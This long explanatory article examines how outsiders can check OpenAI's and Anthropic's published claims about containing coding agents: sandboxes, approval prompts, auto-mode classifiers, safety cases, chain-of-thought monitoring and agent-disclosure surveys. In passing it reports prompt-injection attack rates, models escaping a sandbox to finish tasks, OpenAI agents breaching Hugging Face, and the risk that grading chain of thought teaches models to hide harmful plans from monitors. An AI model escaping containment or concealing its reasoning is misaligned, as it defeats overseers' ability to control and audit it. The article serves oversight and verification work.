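# Checking AI developers' published accounts of how they build and constrain agents

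## What developers publish about their agents, and what it means to check it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. Companies that develop agents, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish accounts of how the software works, which files an agent can touch, how often users approve its actions, and sometimes what went wrong. Customers use these accounts to decide whether to give an agent access to their work, and regulators and researchers use them too. The companies keep much of the underlying evidence private. Anyone with a laptop can test some of the statements, but outsiders have little beyond the company's word for those about internal machines or past decisions.

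### One coding task, from request to finished change

The parts are easiest to see in coding agents. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide for users of the company's coding agent, gives the example request "fix the failing tests". Tests here are small programs that check whether a larger one behaves as it should. A programmer who sees some of them fail types the request and waits.

The request goes first to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. Anthropic's glossary describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

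The next steps are much the same in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an article by one of the company's engineers, describes them in detail. The harness bundles the request with standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. It sends the bundle to the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness executes the command, adds the output to the bundle and sends it all back. In Anthropic's example, the cycle repeats as the agent reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool request.

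The programmer now has some altered files on disk and a message, perhaps "The tests pass", which may be wrong. For this reason, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a paper on how to define "harness", recommends that the harness check the real state with ordinary code rather than rely on the model's message.

Limits on the agent take effect when the harness runs a command. A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. On a programmer's own machine, Codex's default sandbox lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks the network. If the repair needs a software library that the programmer has never installed, downloading it requires the network, so the harness pauses and shows an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow the action. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page on these controls, says that the sandbox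 determines what a command can technically do, while the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A user can turn the prompts off or have a second AI agent review the requests instead.

Telemetry is the set of records that software sends back about how it is used and what it did. For this task, it might include the original request, each command, the attempted download and the name of whoever approved it. It matters who receives these records. Codex can export such a log to a server the customer runs, but OpenAI leaves this off by default. Developers also collect their own usage data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* could therefore report that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, a figure no single customer could calculate from its own logs.

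### Who writes the documents, and for whom

Bolin's article is an engineering post, in which people who built a system explain it, mostly to other engineers and possible customers. The company chooses the subject and the level of detail. Product documentation, such as the two manual pages above, tells users and administrators how to operate the software. Customers who follow a wrong instruction will notice, which is a check that engineering posts lack. But developers revise these pages as the product changes, and many are undated.

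A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. The developer's own research and safety staff write it, and its readers include outside researchers, journalists, officials and corporate buyers. A safety framework is a written policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. It has much the same readers but consists largely of promises about future conduct, which the developer can usually rewrite. An incident report is the developer's account of a failure, written for the people affected and for others who might repeat the mistake. The developer knows more about the failure than anyone else and also has the most to lose from describing it fully.

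Laws against deceiving customers can apply to a false statement in any of these documents, and some newer statutes require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents. Developers are much less often required to give a complete account. No general rule requires a company to write an engineering post, let alone to include everything relevant in it.

Omission is also harder to detect than falsehood. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The paper accepts that developers have legitimate reasons for some omissions. Details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it, and other details are trade secrets. So a gap in a system card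 is weak evidence of concealment, and no evidence that the missing result was good.

Detailed accounts are still useful because they tell readers what to look for, but someone has to do the checking. Willison (2026), a software developer, complained in a blog note that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which leaves him unsure how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's post as an exception.

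### Verification, evaluation and audit

Verification means finding out whether a stated claim is true. Evaluation is a broader term, which Brundage and colleagues apply to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Suppose a company states that its agent asks before deleting a file in 99 cases out of 100. A researcher who tests the agent on a thousand deletions is evaluating it. If she then compares her result with the company's 99%, she is also verifying the claim.

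An audit independently verifies a developer's claims and assesses the developer's practices against a standard. Besides the researcher's question, an auditor would therefore ask whether one unapproved deletion in a hundred is acceptable and what the company does when one happens. The 2026 proposal would give auditors secure access to non-public information, and it uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

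For nearly all claims about agents, checking can only produce evidence that makes the claim more or less likely. None of this checking is verification in the mathematical sense, which means proving that a program has some property under stated assumptions.

Concern about unverifiable claims by AI developers predates coding agents. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), with contributors from some thirty institutions including OpenAI, examined how developers could prove what they said about themselves. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but the report said outsiders were "often ill-equipped" to tell whether a developer's actions matched them. It compared this with air travel, where passengers' trust in an aircraft depends on the technology, norms and laws around airline safety much more than on the manufacturer's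 publicity.

The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be false and open to testing with evidence and arguments. "We will keep to the data rules we have published" comes closer to this standard than "We will act in society's interests", which is too vague. The report listed ten mechanisms that would make such claims easier to check, from third-party audits to secure hardware, but acknowledged that some important claims would remain hard to verify whatever mechanisms were built.

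It also borrowed a method called claims, arguments and evidence from nuclear and aviation safety. The claim is an assertion, the evidence might be a test result or a design document, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The method requires engineers to write the argument down because an unstated argument is easy to get wrong.

The 2020 report considered vagueness perhaps the most critical obstacle, and it has since decreased in one part of the field. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists settings for the coding agents used by the company's employees, line by line. A reader can know exactly what the company claims about those machines yet have no way to inspect one. Access has improved less than precision. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products.

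### Five kinds of claim

How much access a check requires depends on what kind of thing the developer has asserted. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Design of released software | "The agent cannot write outside the project folder unless the user agrees." | The source code of the released version, and tests on one's own machine |
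| Configuration of the developer's own systems | "Agents on our engineers' laptops can reach only approved websites." | The settings in force on those laptops, with logs of their connections |
| Measurement from private data | "Users reject one approval prompt in twenty." | The usage records, and the exact rule for counting |
| Benchmark result | "Our model solves 80% of the tasks in a public coding test." | A repeat run with the same model version, harness and settings, and transcripts of the original run |
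| Process or past event | "Two reviewers from outside the project approved the release." | Records from the time, and interviews with the people involved |

Outsiders can check a developer's account best when the software is released. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line version and supplies a command that runs any program the user chooses inside the sandbox, so anyone can see what the sandbox blocks. However, even a full reading of that code would not reveal all of the model's instructions. Bolin explains that the text the model receives begins with a system message, which carries more weight than any other instruction, and that OpenAI's server controls its content.

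Whether an outsider can check a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, depends on what the developer has released. If both the tasks and the model are public, anyone with enough money and time can repeat the test. But the developer may have used its own harness, allowed more attempts, or tested a version it never sold. A different score from an outside run then reflects the difference between the two set-ups, and may not show whether the original report was honest.

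Private measurements can also be checked against the wrong data. If a company's own staff approve 70% of prompts, that doesn't refute Anthropic's 93%, which describes a different and much larger group of users. To check the figure, someone would need the underlying records and would have to know which users and months it covers and whether it counts prompts that a standing rule approved.

Claims about a developer's own configuration are in principle as easy to settle as claims about released software, because the configuration is stored on machines that can be inspected. An investigator first has to get access to those machines, and then make sure that the ones the developer shows are representative of the rest. Claims about past events, such as whether anyone approved a release, can't be checked by rerunning anything, so an investigator has to reconstruct what happened from messages, logs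 and memories. A note that a reviewer wrote on the day is better evidence than a summary the company wrote six months later.

Statements that something did not happen are even harder to check, whatever their kind. To confirm "we found no other incidents", an investigator must show that the company's search covered every relevant system. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core difficulty for audits that aim at the highest levels of confidence.

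### The scope of a claim

Every claim has a scope, meaning the product, environment, model version and dates it applies to. Many wrong conclusions about agents come from applying a true statement outside its scope.

A developer might claim that an agent cannot write outside the project folder and cite a test in which a command tries to do so and the operating system refuses. This test proves the claim only if every action the agent takes is restricted in the same way, which is not true of Codex. Bolin states that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, which runs commands. Users can connect tools from other suppliers, and those have to enforce their own limits. The test result is sound for the shell tool, but it doesn't show whether the other tools can write outside the folder.

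Product names can hide similar differences. "Codex" refers to both a program on the user's computer and a cloud service, so a claim about what Codex can access may be true of only one of them. The local version relies on the computer's operating system to enforce its limits. The cloud version runs in isolated containers that OpenAI manages. It can use the network during set-up, but is offline by default once the agent starts work.

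The environment matters most where a company describes its own practice. OpenAI says the settings it publishes apply to local uses of Codex through the desktop app, the command line and the code editor extension. Even if that description is entirely accurate, a reader would still know nothing about the limits on agents in a training cluster, the linked computers on which a company trains new models. An unreleased model may be using tools there under different permissions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole organisation's risk from one part, such as a single component. They also note that a model can cause harm without leaving the company that made it.

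The same paper also warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It calls for every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Even a small change can be enough, such as a new default setting in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in one popular code editor start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. In earlier versions, that was the default only on certain subscription plans. Two reviewers on other plans could therefore correctly report different defaults if one tested version 2.1.283 and the other tested the version before it.

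## What three published engineering accounts claim, and who could check each claim

Three documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 contain all five kinds of claim between them. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (8 May) describes how OpenAI limits the coding agent its own employees use. *How we contain Claude across products* (25 May) describes how Anthropic limits the agents it sells. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) is a set of guidelines for training the most capable models.

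### Three Anthropic products and three kinds of isolation

Anthropic's post is about limiting the damage when something goes wrong with an agent. A user may ask for something harmful, the model may do something nobody asked for, or an attacker may plant instructions in material the agent reads. Supervision by a person or a second model can catch some of the resulting harmful actions. Containment limits what the agent can reach, and Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort there. It argues that training and supervision only make a harmful action less likely, while a boundary around the agent works the same way whatever caused the action.

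Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, can write and run code. The code runs in a container, a closed-off environment on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last for one session. Anthropic built the container on gVisor, an established tool that stands between a program and the server's operating system. The code can't reach files on the user's computer, so it can neither damage them nor work on them.

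Claude Code has to run on the user's machine to be of much use. At first, Anthropic let it read files freely but required approval for writing files, running commands and using the network. Within weeks, the company noticed that users were paying less attention to the approval prompts. It then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's security features. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files, write within the project folder and work largely without interruption, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic has published the sandbox's source code, so outsiders can examine it.

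Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work. Anthropic assumes that Cowork's users, unlike programmers, can't judge whether a command is safe, so approval prompts would do little to protect them. The company therefore put the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the user's real one and has its own operating system. The agent could see only the folder the user had picked and a folder of Claude's own files. Passwords and other credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

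Anthropic later changed this design because Cowork stopped working entirely whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It moved the harness's main loop out of the virtual machine and kept only the agent's code execution inside. It also moved out the local connectors, which link the agent to other programs on the same computer. Anthropic says that moving the loop made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach. That is plausible, but the post has no test results to support it. Anthropic had praised the original design because nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception, and it doesn't say whether this is still true. The post's summary table lists Cowork as a "sealed VM", so a customer who read only the table might assume that the connectors are inside the virtual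 machine too.

Designs like these change partly because the models do. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, about a hosted service that runs long tasks for customers, explains that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do on its own, which become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness reset that text. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the problem was gone and the resets were no longer useful.

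A useless reset does little harm, but a safeguard that depends on the model being unable to do something could fail if the next model can do it. Anthropic gives the example of access tokens, the digital keys that let a program into other services. It chose to keep the tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them, rather than limit what each token permits, which would have meant guessing what Claude can't do with a limited token.

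The hosted service is also harder to check than a program on one's own computer. Anthropic split it into a harness, a sandbox and a log of each session, and fixed how these parts communicate so that engineers can replace any of them without disturbing the others. Anthropic could therefore replace the harness after a customer has tested the service, and nothing on the customer's screen would show the change.

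### What the percentages leave out

Anthropic's May post gives several percentages for how well its safeguards and its users' supervision work. To interpret a percentage, a reader needs to know whose behaviour or which tests it covers, when the company collected the data, what the percentage is a share of, and how the company decided what to count. The post gives few of these details. The two figures for auto mode are for the classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

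| Figure | Sample | Period | Denominator | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 93% of permission prompts approved | No, only "users" | No | Permission prompts, without their number | No rule for what counts as an approval |
| 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox | No | No | Prompts without the sandbox, but not whether per user, task or hour | No |
| About 83% of overeager actions caught by auto mode | No | No | Overeager actions, without their number | No definition of "overeager" |
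| About 0.4% of benign commands blocked by auto mode | No | No | Benign commands, without their number | No definition of "benign" |
| Attack success of about 0.1% on one attempt | Partly: the benchmark and the model, Claude Opus 4.7, but not the number of test cases | No | Single attempts, without their number | Only by reference to the benchmark |
| Attack success of 5–6% after 100 attempts | Partly, as for one attempt | No | Unclear, presumably test cases | Only by reference to the benchmark |

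Gaps like these are normal in an engineering post, and a company may publish the details elsewhere. But someone who quotes the figures from this post alone can't say whose behaviour they describe.

The missing dates matter most for the 93% approval rate. Anthropic mentions it alongside its older practice of asking at every step, which suggests that it predates the sandbox. If users then approved 93 of every 100 prompts, and the sandbox removed 84 of those 100, 16 would remain. The two published figures are consistent with a current approval rate anywhere from 56% (9 of 16), if the remaining prompts include all 7 that users refused, to 100%, if they include none.

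Anthropic treats the 93% approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue. That may be right, but telemetry records only the click, not whether the user read the prompt. Attentive users would also approve 93% of the agent's requests if 93% of them were reasonable. A better test of fatigue would be how often people approve requests they ought to refuse, or how their refusals change over a long session. Anthropic asserts that attention falls as prompts accumulate but gives no figures. It reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users and also interrupt the agent more often. It explains this as a switch from approving each step to intervening when the agent goes off track, which would not mean that these users had stopped paying attention.

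For auto mode, the important missing number is how often agents do something overeager. If 100 out of 100,000 actions were overeager, and "actions" and "commands" mean the same thing, auto mode would stop 83 of the overeager actions and let 17 through. It would also block about 400 harmless actions, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. If 1,000 of the actions were overeager, auto mode would let 170 through at the same error rates, and about two thirds of its blocks would be justified. It is also unclear whether the rates come from real use or from a test set that Anthropic prepared. Anthropic does warn that auto mode is one layer of protection inside a sandbox and does not replace the sandbox.

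The attack figures are better documented because Anthropic identifies the test as the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. The benchmark measures how often prompt injection succeeds. Prompt injection means getting an agent to follow an attacker's instructions, for instance by hiding them in a web page it reads. The "100 adaptive attempts" are attacks that change after earlier ones fail.

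A reader can check with arithmetic alone whether the two attack figures are consistent. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic reports 5–6%, although attackers who adapt should do better than independent attempts. The gap may be due to rounding, since a true rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and give 5.5% after 100 attempts. Or the successes may cluster in a few vulnerable test cases, while attacks on the rest almost never work. The average would then greatly understate the risk to a customer whose work resembles one of the vulnerable cases. Only results for each test case could show which explanation is right.

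### The mistakes that Anthropic reports

Four sections of Anthropic's post are headed "Risk we missed". They cover flaws in how Claude Code starts up, a staff exercise in which the model carried out a harmful request, a way for data to leave Cowork, and the fact that customers' security software cannot inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic also mentions, without dates or numbers, that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

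These admissions make the rest of the post more believable, because they could put off customers and a company that only wanted to advertise would have left them out. They are also specific enough that the people involved could contradict them if they were false. The post gives a full count for only one success rate, and it is unflattering. In the staff exercise, in February 2026, the model carried out the harmful request in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic also says that the logs it offers to customers' security teams are not equivalent to live monitoring.

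However, Anthropic learned of three of these four problems from outsiders. Security researchers reported the start-up flaws and the data leak, and customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. Outsiders who know about a problem can publish it themselves, so the company gives up less by admitting it. Anthropic could easily have kept only the staff exercise to itself, so disclosing that exercise is stronger evidence of candour, but it is a single case.

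The list isn't complete, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. The post refers to "our most consequential incident" and to two of the incidents that taught the company the most, which implies that there were others. Readers can't tell how many there were or why Anthropic chose these. The choice matters because Anthropic draws from them the general lesson that mature, widely used security tools held up while the parts it had built itself failed. The examples fit that lesson, but they would also fit it if the company had picked them to illustrate it. To test the lesson, an investigator would need every security report Anthropic received in the period, including any in which a standard tool failed. Brundage and colleagues describe this completeness problem, which more candour about individual cases doesn't solve.

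### How OpenAI limits Codex on its own machines

OpenAI's May post has no percentages at all. It explains a policy in prose and illustrates it with short excerpts from configuration files.

The policy excerpts permit only two sandbox modes. Codex can read but not write in one, and can write inside approved folders in the other. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the planned action and the recent context. It can approve low-risk requests, and riskier ones if the user has given enough authority. Anything else goes to the employee. Separate rules let common, harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and either block certain dangerous commands or send them for review.

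OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex's web searches return OpenAI's stored copies of pages rather than live ones. Administrators set some of these controls as requirements that employees can't override. Codex's logs record requests, approvals and which network connections OpenAI's rules allowed or refused. If security software on a laptop raises an alarm, an AI system reviews these logs and sends its analysis to the security team.

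OpenAI says its network policy is not to run Codex with "open-ended outbound access". This rules out unrestricted connections, but it would still allow a long list of permitted websites, or a reviewing agent that approves nearly every unfamiliar one. An outsider would need the full list and the approval rate to know how strict the policy is. OpenAI has much of this information, since it says it uses the logs to see how often the network controls block a connection or trigger an approval request, but it doesn't publish the results.

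The configuration excerpts illustrate the kind of rule OpenAI uses, but they are not reliable evidence of the exact rules in force. One has an obvious placeholder where the identifier of OpenAI's company account should be. Other values look like samples, since the list of blocked websites has one entry and the list of allowed websites has two. OpenAI may well have shortened the lists or removed details for good security reasons.

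OpenAI also doesn't make clear which settings are compulsory. The permitted sandbox modes and the network rules are in a requirements file, but the settings for the reviewing agent, login and logging are in an ordinary configuration file, and OpenAI doesn't say whether employees can change those. It also says it tests different configurations by team, user group or environment, so a genuine file from one laptop might not match the file on another.

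A customer could copy the excerpts into their own installation of Codex and test whether the restrictions work. If they do, that would show that OpenAI could run Codex as it describes. Someone would have to inspect OpenAI employees' machines to check whether it does so on every one.

The policy doesn't cover the clusters where OpenAI trains new models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, points out that those models may not have finished their safety training. In July, two months after the Codex post, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was a serious failure of containment at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the May description of employees' laptops was false.

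### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a simple program or another AI model. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model.

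The term "safety case" comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the term to a training run, before anyone deploys the result. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. Even a perfect safety case for training would therefore show only that the model was safe to train, and its users would need a separate argument that it is safe to use.

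According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that developers:

- review training data both with AI agents and by hand;
- penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks;
- track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress;
- use models from the current training run to search for weaknesses in the sandboxes;
- store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards;
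- monitor agents live, with alerts to a person on call and an automatic pause.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the management practices OpenAI proposes for training runs. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

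Nearly all of the September guidelines are recommendations for what developers should do. OpenAI calls them initial and describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and IT之家 reports that the company had begun to put the recommendations into practice. None of this is evidence that a particular run followed them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases, monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and has restructured its research systems to cut training clusters off from the internet. These claims are more useful to an investigator than the guidelines because they describe what the company does and can be true or false, though they still rest on OpenAI's word.

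The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that following all of the guidelines would put the industry far ahead of where it was but wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He saw gaps in the guidelines, including one about incidents, which he thought should include a model's attempt to misbehave even if a safeguard prevents it. He also worried about the approach of listing risks and practices. That worry seems right, because a safety case needs an argument for why the evidence makes the run safe, and a developer could complete every item on a list without having that argument.

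### Whether graders see the model's chain of thought

OpenAI has a guideline against showing automated graders a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers read this text, often with the help of other models, to look for signs of harmful plans. If graders also receive it, they may give lower scores when the reasoning looks bad. Training could then teach the model to leave signs of such plans out of its reasoning without changing its behavior, and the developer would lose a warning sign.

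The Indian Express presents this guideline as a recommendation, but people sometimes shorten it to "graders do not see the chain of thought", as if it described what happens. That would be false as a description of OpenAI's past training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's admission that graders had access to chains of thought ("CoT") during part of the training of several recent models. The review adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the chains of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

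OpenAI discovered the error after it built a system to automatically detect when graders were given the chain of thought and ran it on past training. Before that, a senior researcher at the company could have honestly but wrongly said that this never happened, so a signed statement or an interview would not have revealed the problem. To check the claim, an assessor has to look at the input each grader received in every run the claim covers.

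OpenAI then investigated whether the error had done harm and concluded, mainly from two findings, that a substantial effect was unlikely. Graders' access to the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to their scores, and a measure of monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

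Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of his extra concern about the affected models. But the evidence is much better at ruling out a large effect than a small one that matters. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked down only these attempts, it would have marked down about 15 in every million training attempts. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might then have learned never to mention the goal, while OpenAI's overall measures hardly changed. The reviewer put the chance of an outcome like this at perhaps 3%.

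How worrying those 15 in a million are depends on the total number of attempts, and OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood called this the most important fact missing from the company's account. Even a tiny share of a very large training run could be more training than most published experiments on the subject have used. OpenAI ran its own experiments, in which similar exposure did not change various features of the chain of thought. Most of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood found them convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but those features did not include rare mentions of a dangerous goal.

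The review also shows how much the strength of OpenAI's argument depends on readers' trust in the company. If readers assume that the facts OpenAI left out would support its conclusion, the argument looks very reasonable. If they ignore its unsupported statements, the argument gets somewhat weaker. If they assume that OpenAI selected its evidence to persuade them, the argument is "absolutely not convincing", in Redwood's words. The review did improve OpenAI's account. Redwood couldn't evaluate some key claims in an early draft, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

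Developers couldn't rely on chains of thought indefinitely even if graders never saw another one. Redwood points out that a model may learn unreliable reasoning from the output of earlier models, and that training on a model's final answers can also affect its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. It measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. It concludes from these measures, which are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. An investigator who confirmed that graders were kept away from the chain of thought would therefore have checked one premise of the safety case and would still need to check whether the monitoring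 works.

### Twelve claims and how to check them

The table sorts claims from the three documents by kind. The claims about graders and about senior managers' vetoes come from press reports of OpenAI's guidelines, so an assessor would first have to find out whether OpenAI claims it followed those guidelines in the run in question.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Source | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
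| Design of released software | Claude Code's sandbox blocks the network by default | Anthropic | Any user, by trying to connect from inside the sandbox on a stated version and reading the published code |
| Design of released software | Code that Cowork runs can see only the user's chosen folder and Claude's own | Anthropic | Any user with some technical skill, by listing the files visible from inside the virtual machine |
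| Configuration of the developer's own systems | Claude.ai runs each session's code in a temporary container on isolated servers | Anthropic | Users can see whether files disappear; only an assessor with access to the servers can check their isolation |
| Configuration of the developer's own systems | Codex has no open-ended outbound access at OpenAI | OpenAI | An assessor inside OpenAI, with the live rules and connection logs from laptops that the assessor picks |
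| Configuration of the developer's own systems | OpenAI's employees cannot override the required sandbox modes | OpenAI | Customers can test the feature; an assessor inside OpenAI can check whether it is active on every machine |
| Measurement from private data | Users approved about 93% of permission prompts | Anthropic | An assessor with the telemetry and the counting rule |
| Measurement from private data | The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% | Anthropic | An assessor with the telemetry; users can run the same tasks with and without the sandbox, but only for their own work |
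| Measurement from private data | Auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions | Anthropic | An assessor with the original cases and labels; researchers can build their own test, but with a different definition |
| Benchmark result | Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic | Gray Swan, or researchers with the same tasks, model, safeguards and method of attack |
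| Process or past event | Anthropic fixed the reported start-up flaws in Claude Code | Anthropic | The people who reported them, by repeating their tests on the old and new versions |
| Process or past event | Automated graders did not see the chain of thought in a given training run | OpenAI's guideline, via The Indian Express | An assessor with the training code and a record of every grader's input |
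| Process or past event | Senior managers could each veto a given training run | OpenAI's guideline, via IT之家 | An assessor with the approval records, who can also interview the managers and ask about past refusals |

Outsiders can check only part of some of these claims. A customer can find out whether Codex lets an administrator lock the sandbox settings, but has to trust OpenAI that its own administrators locked them. Someone who confirms that the feature exists could easily become more confident that OpenAI uses it than the test justifies.

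Outsiders have begun to get the access needed to check the private claims. In summer 2026, researchers from Redwood and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's internal code and documents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found flaws in the company's monitoring and had not verified its fixes. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive source code and training data where their work requires it, and METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that another assessor, Apollo Research, will examine several claims, including that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its developers.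 If assessors had the graders' inputs, they could determine whether the graders saw the chain of thought, but only in the runs they examine.

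## Surveys of what developers disclose about their agents

Researchers survey many developers and record what each has made public, which can show whether the gaps found by reading a few documents closely are typical. The AI Agent Index covers individual agents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, and the AI Safety Index grades companies on safety more broadly. All three rely on public documents and on what companies choose to tell the researchers.

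### How the AI Agent Index covered 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers used AI research tools to identify 95 candidates, and checked the list against earlier lists and with two experts on the Chinese market.

To qualify, an agent had to work largely without supervision, pursue broad goals, change things through its tools and cope with vague instructions. It counted as pursuing broad goals if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. The agent also had to be significant by one of several measures: 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined certain industry bodies or safety commitments. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without engineering skills.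 This requirement excluded agents that companies use only internally and agents that only write code, though Claude Code and Codex were included because people can use them for other work.

Thirty agents remained: 12 chat applications, 5 that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, or 1,350 in total, on the product, the company, the technical design, the user's control over the agent, its dealings with websites and other software, and its safety. Seven of the researchers divided the fields among themselves, each filling in the same ones for every agent to keep the standard consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that something didn't exist. They didn't test the agents, and even for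 open-source agents they read the documentation and not the code.

On 12 December 2025, the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. 23% replied, and 4 of 30 made substantive comments. A company has an obvious reason to point out a safety document that the researchers missed, so the lack of replies is weak evidence that the gaps in the entries are real. It is weak because the request arrived just before the holidays and may never have reached anyone who could have corrected the entries.

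### What developers disclose about safety

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of these gaps are in the eight safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% in the other fields. The table gives Staufer and colleagues' counts for particular kinds of information.

| Information | Agents with it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
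| A safety or trust framework | 15 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Third-party testing | 3, with 4 more unclear |

The low number of agent-specific system cards matters because most of these developers build on someone else's model. They can cite that model's system card, but the model's developer didn't test the model in the agent's harness. The sandbox figure is harder to interpret because the nine agents are mostly coding tools and browser agents, and a business platform may well isolate its agents on its own servers without describing how.

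The AI Agent Index also singles out 13 of its 30 agents as having what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. According to its *Further Details* page, only four of these have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. None of the other 17 agents, which have less autonomy, has one. On this measure, more autonomous agents are better documented, though people often cite the result as a sign of the opposite. Customers still have reason to worry about the remaining nine frontier agents, which can do a great deal without supervision and have no public evidence that anyone tested them for safety as agents.

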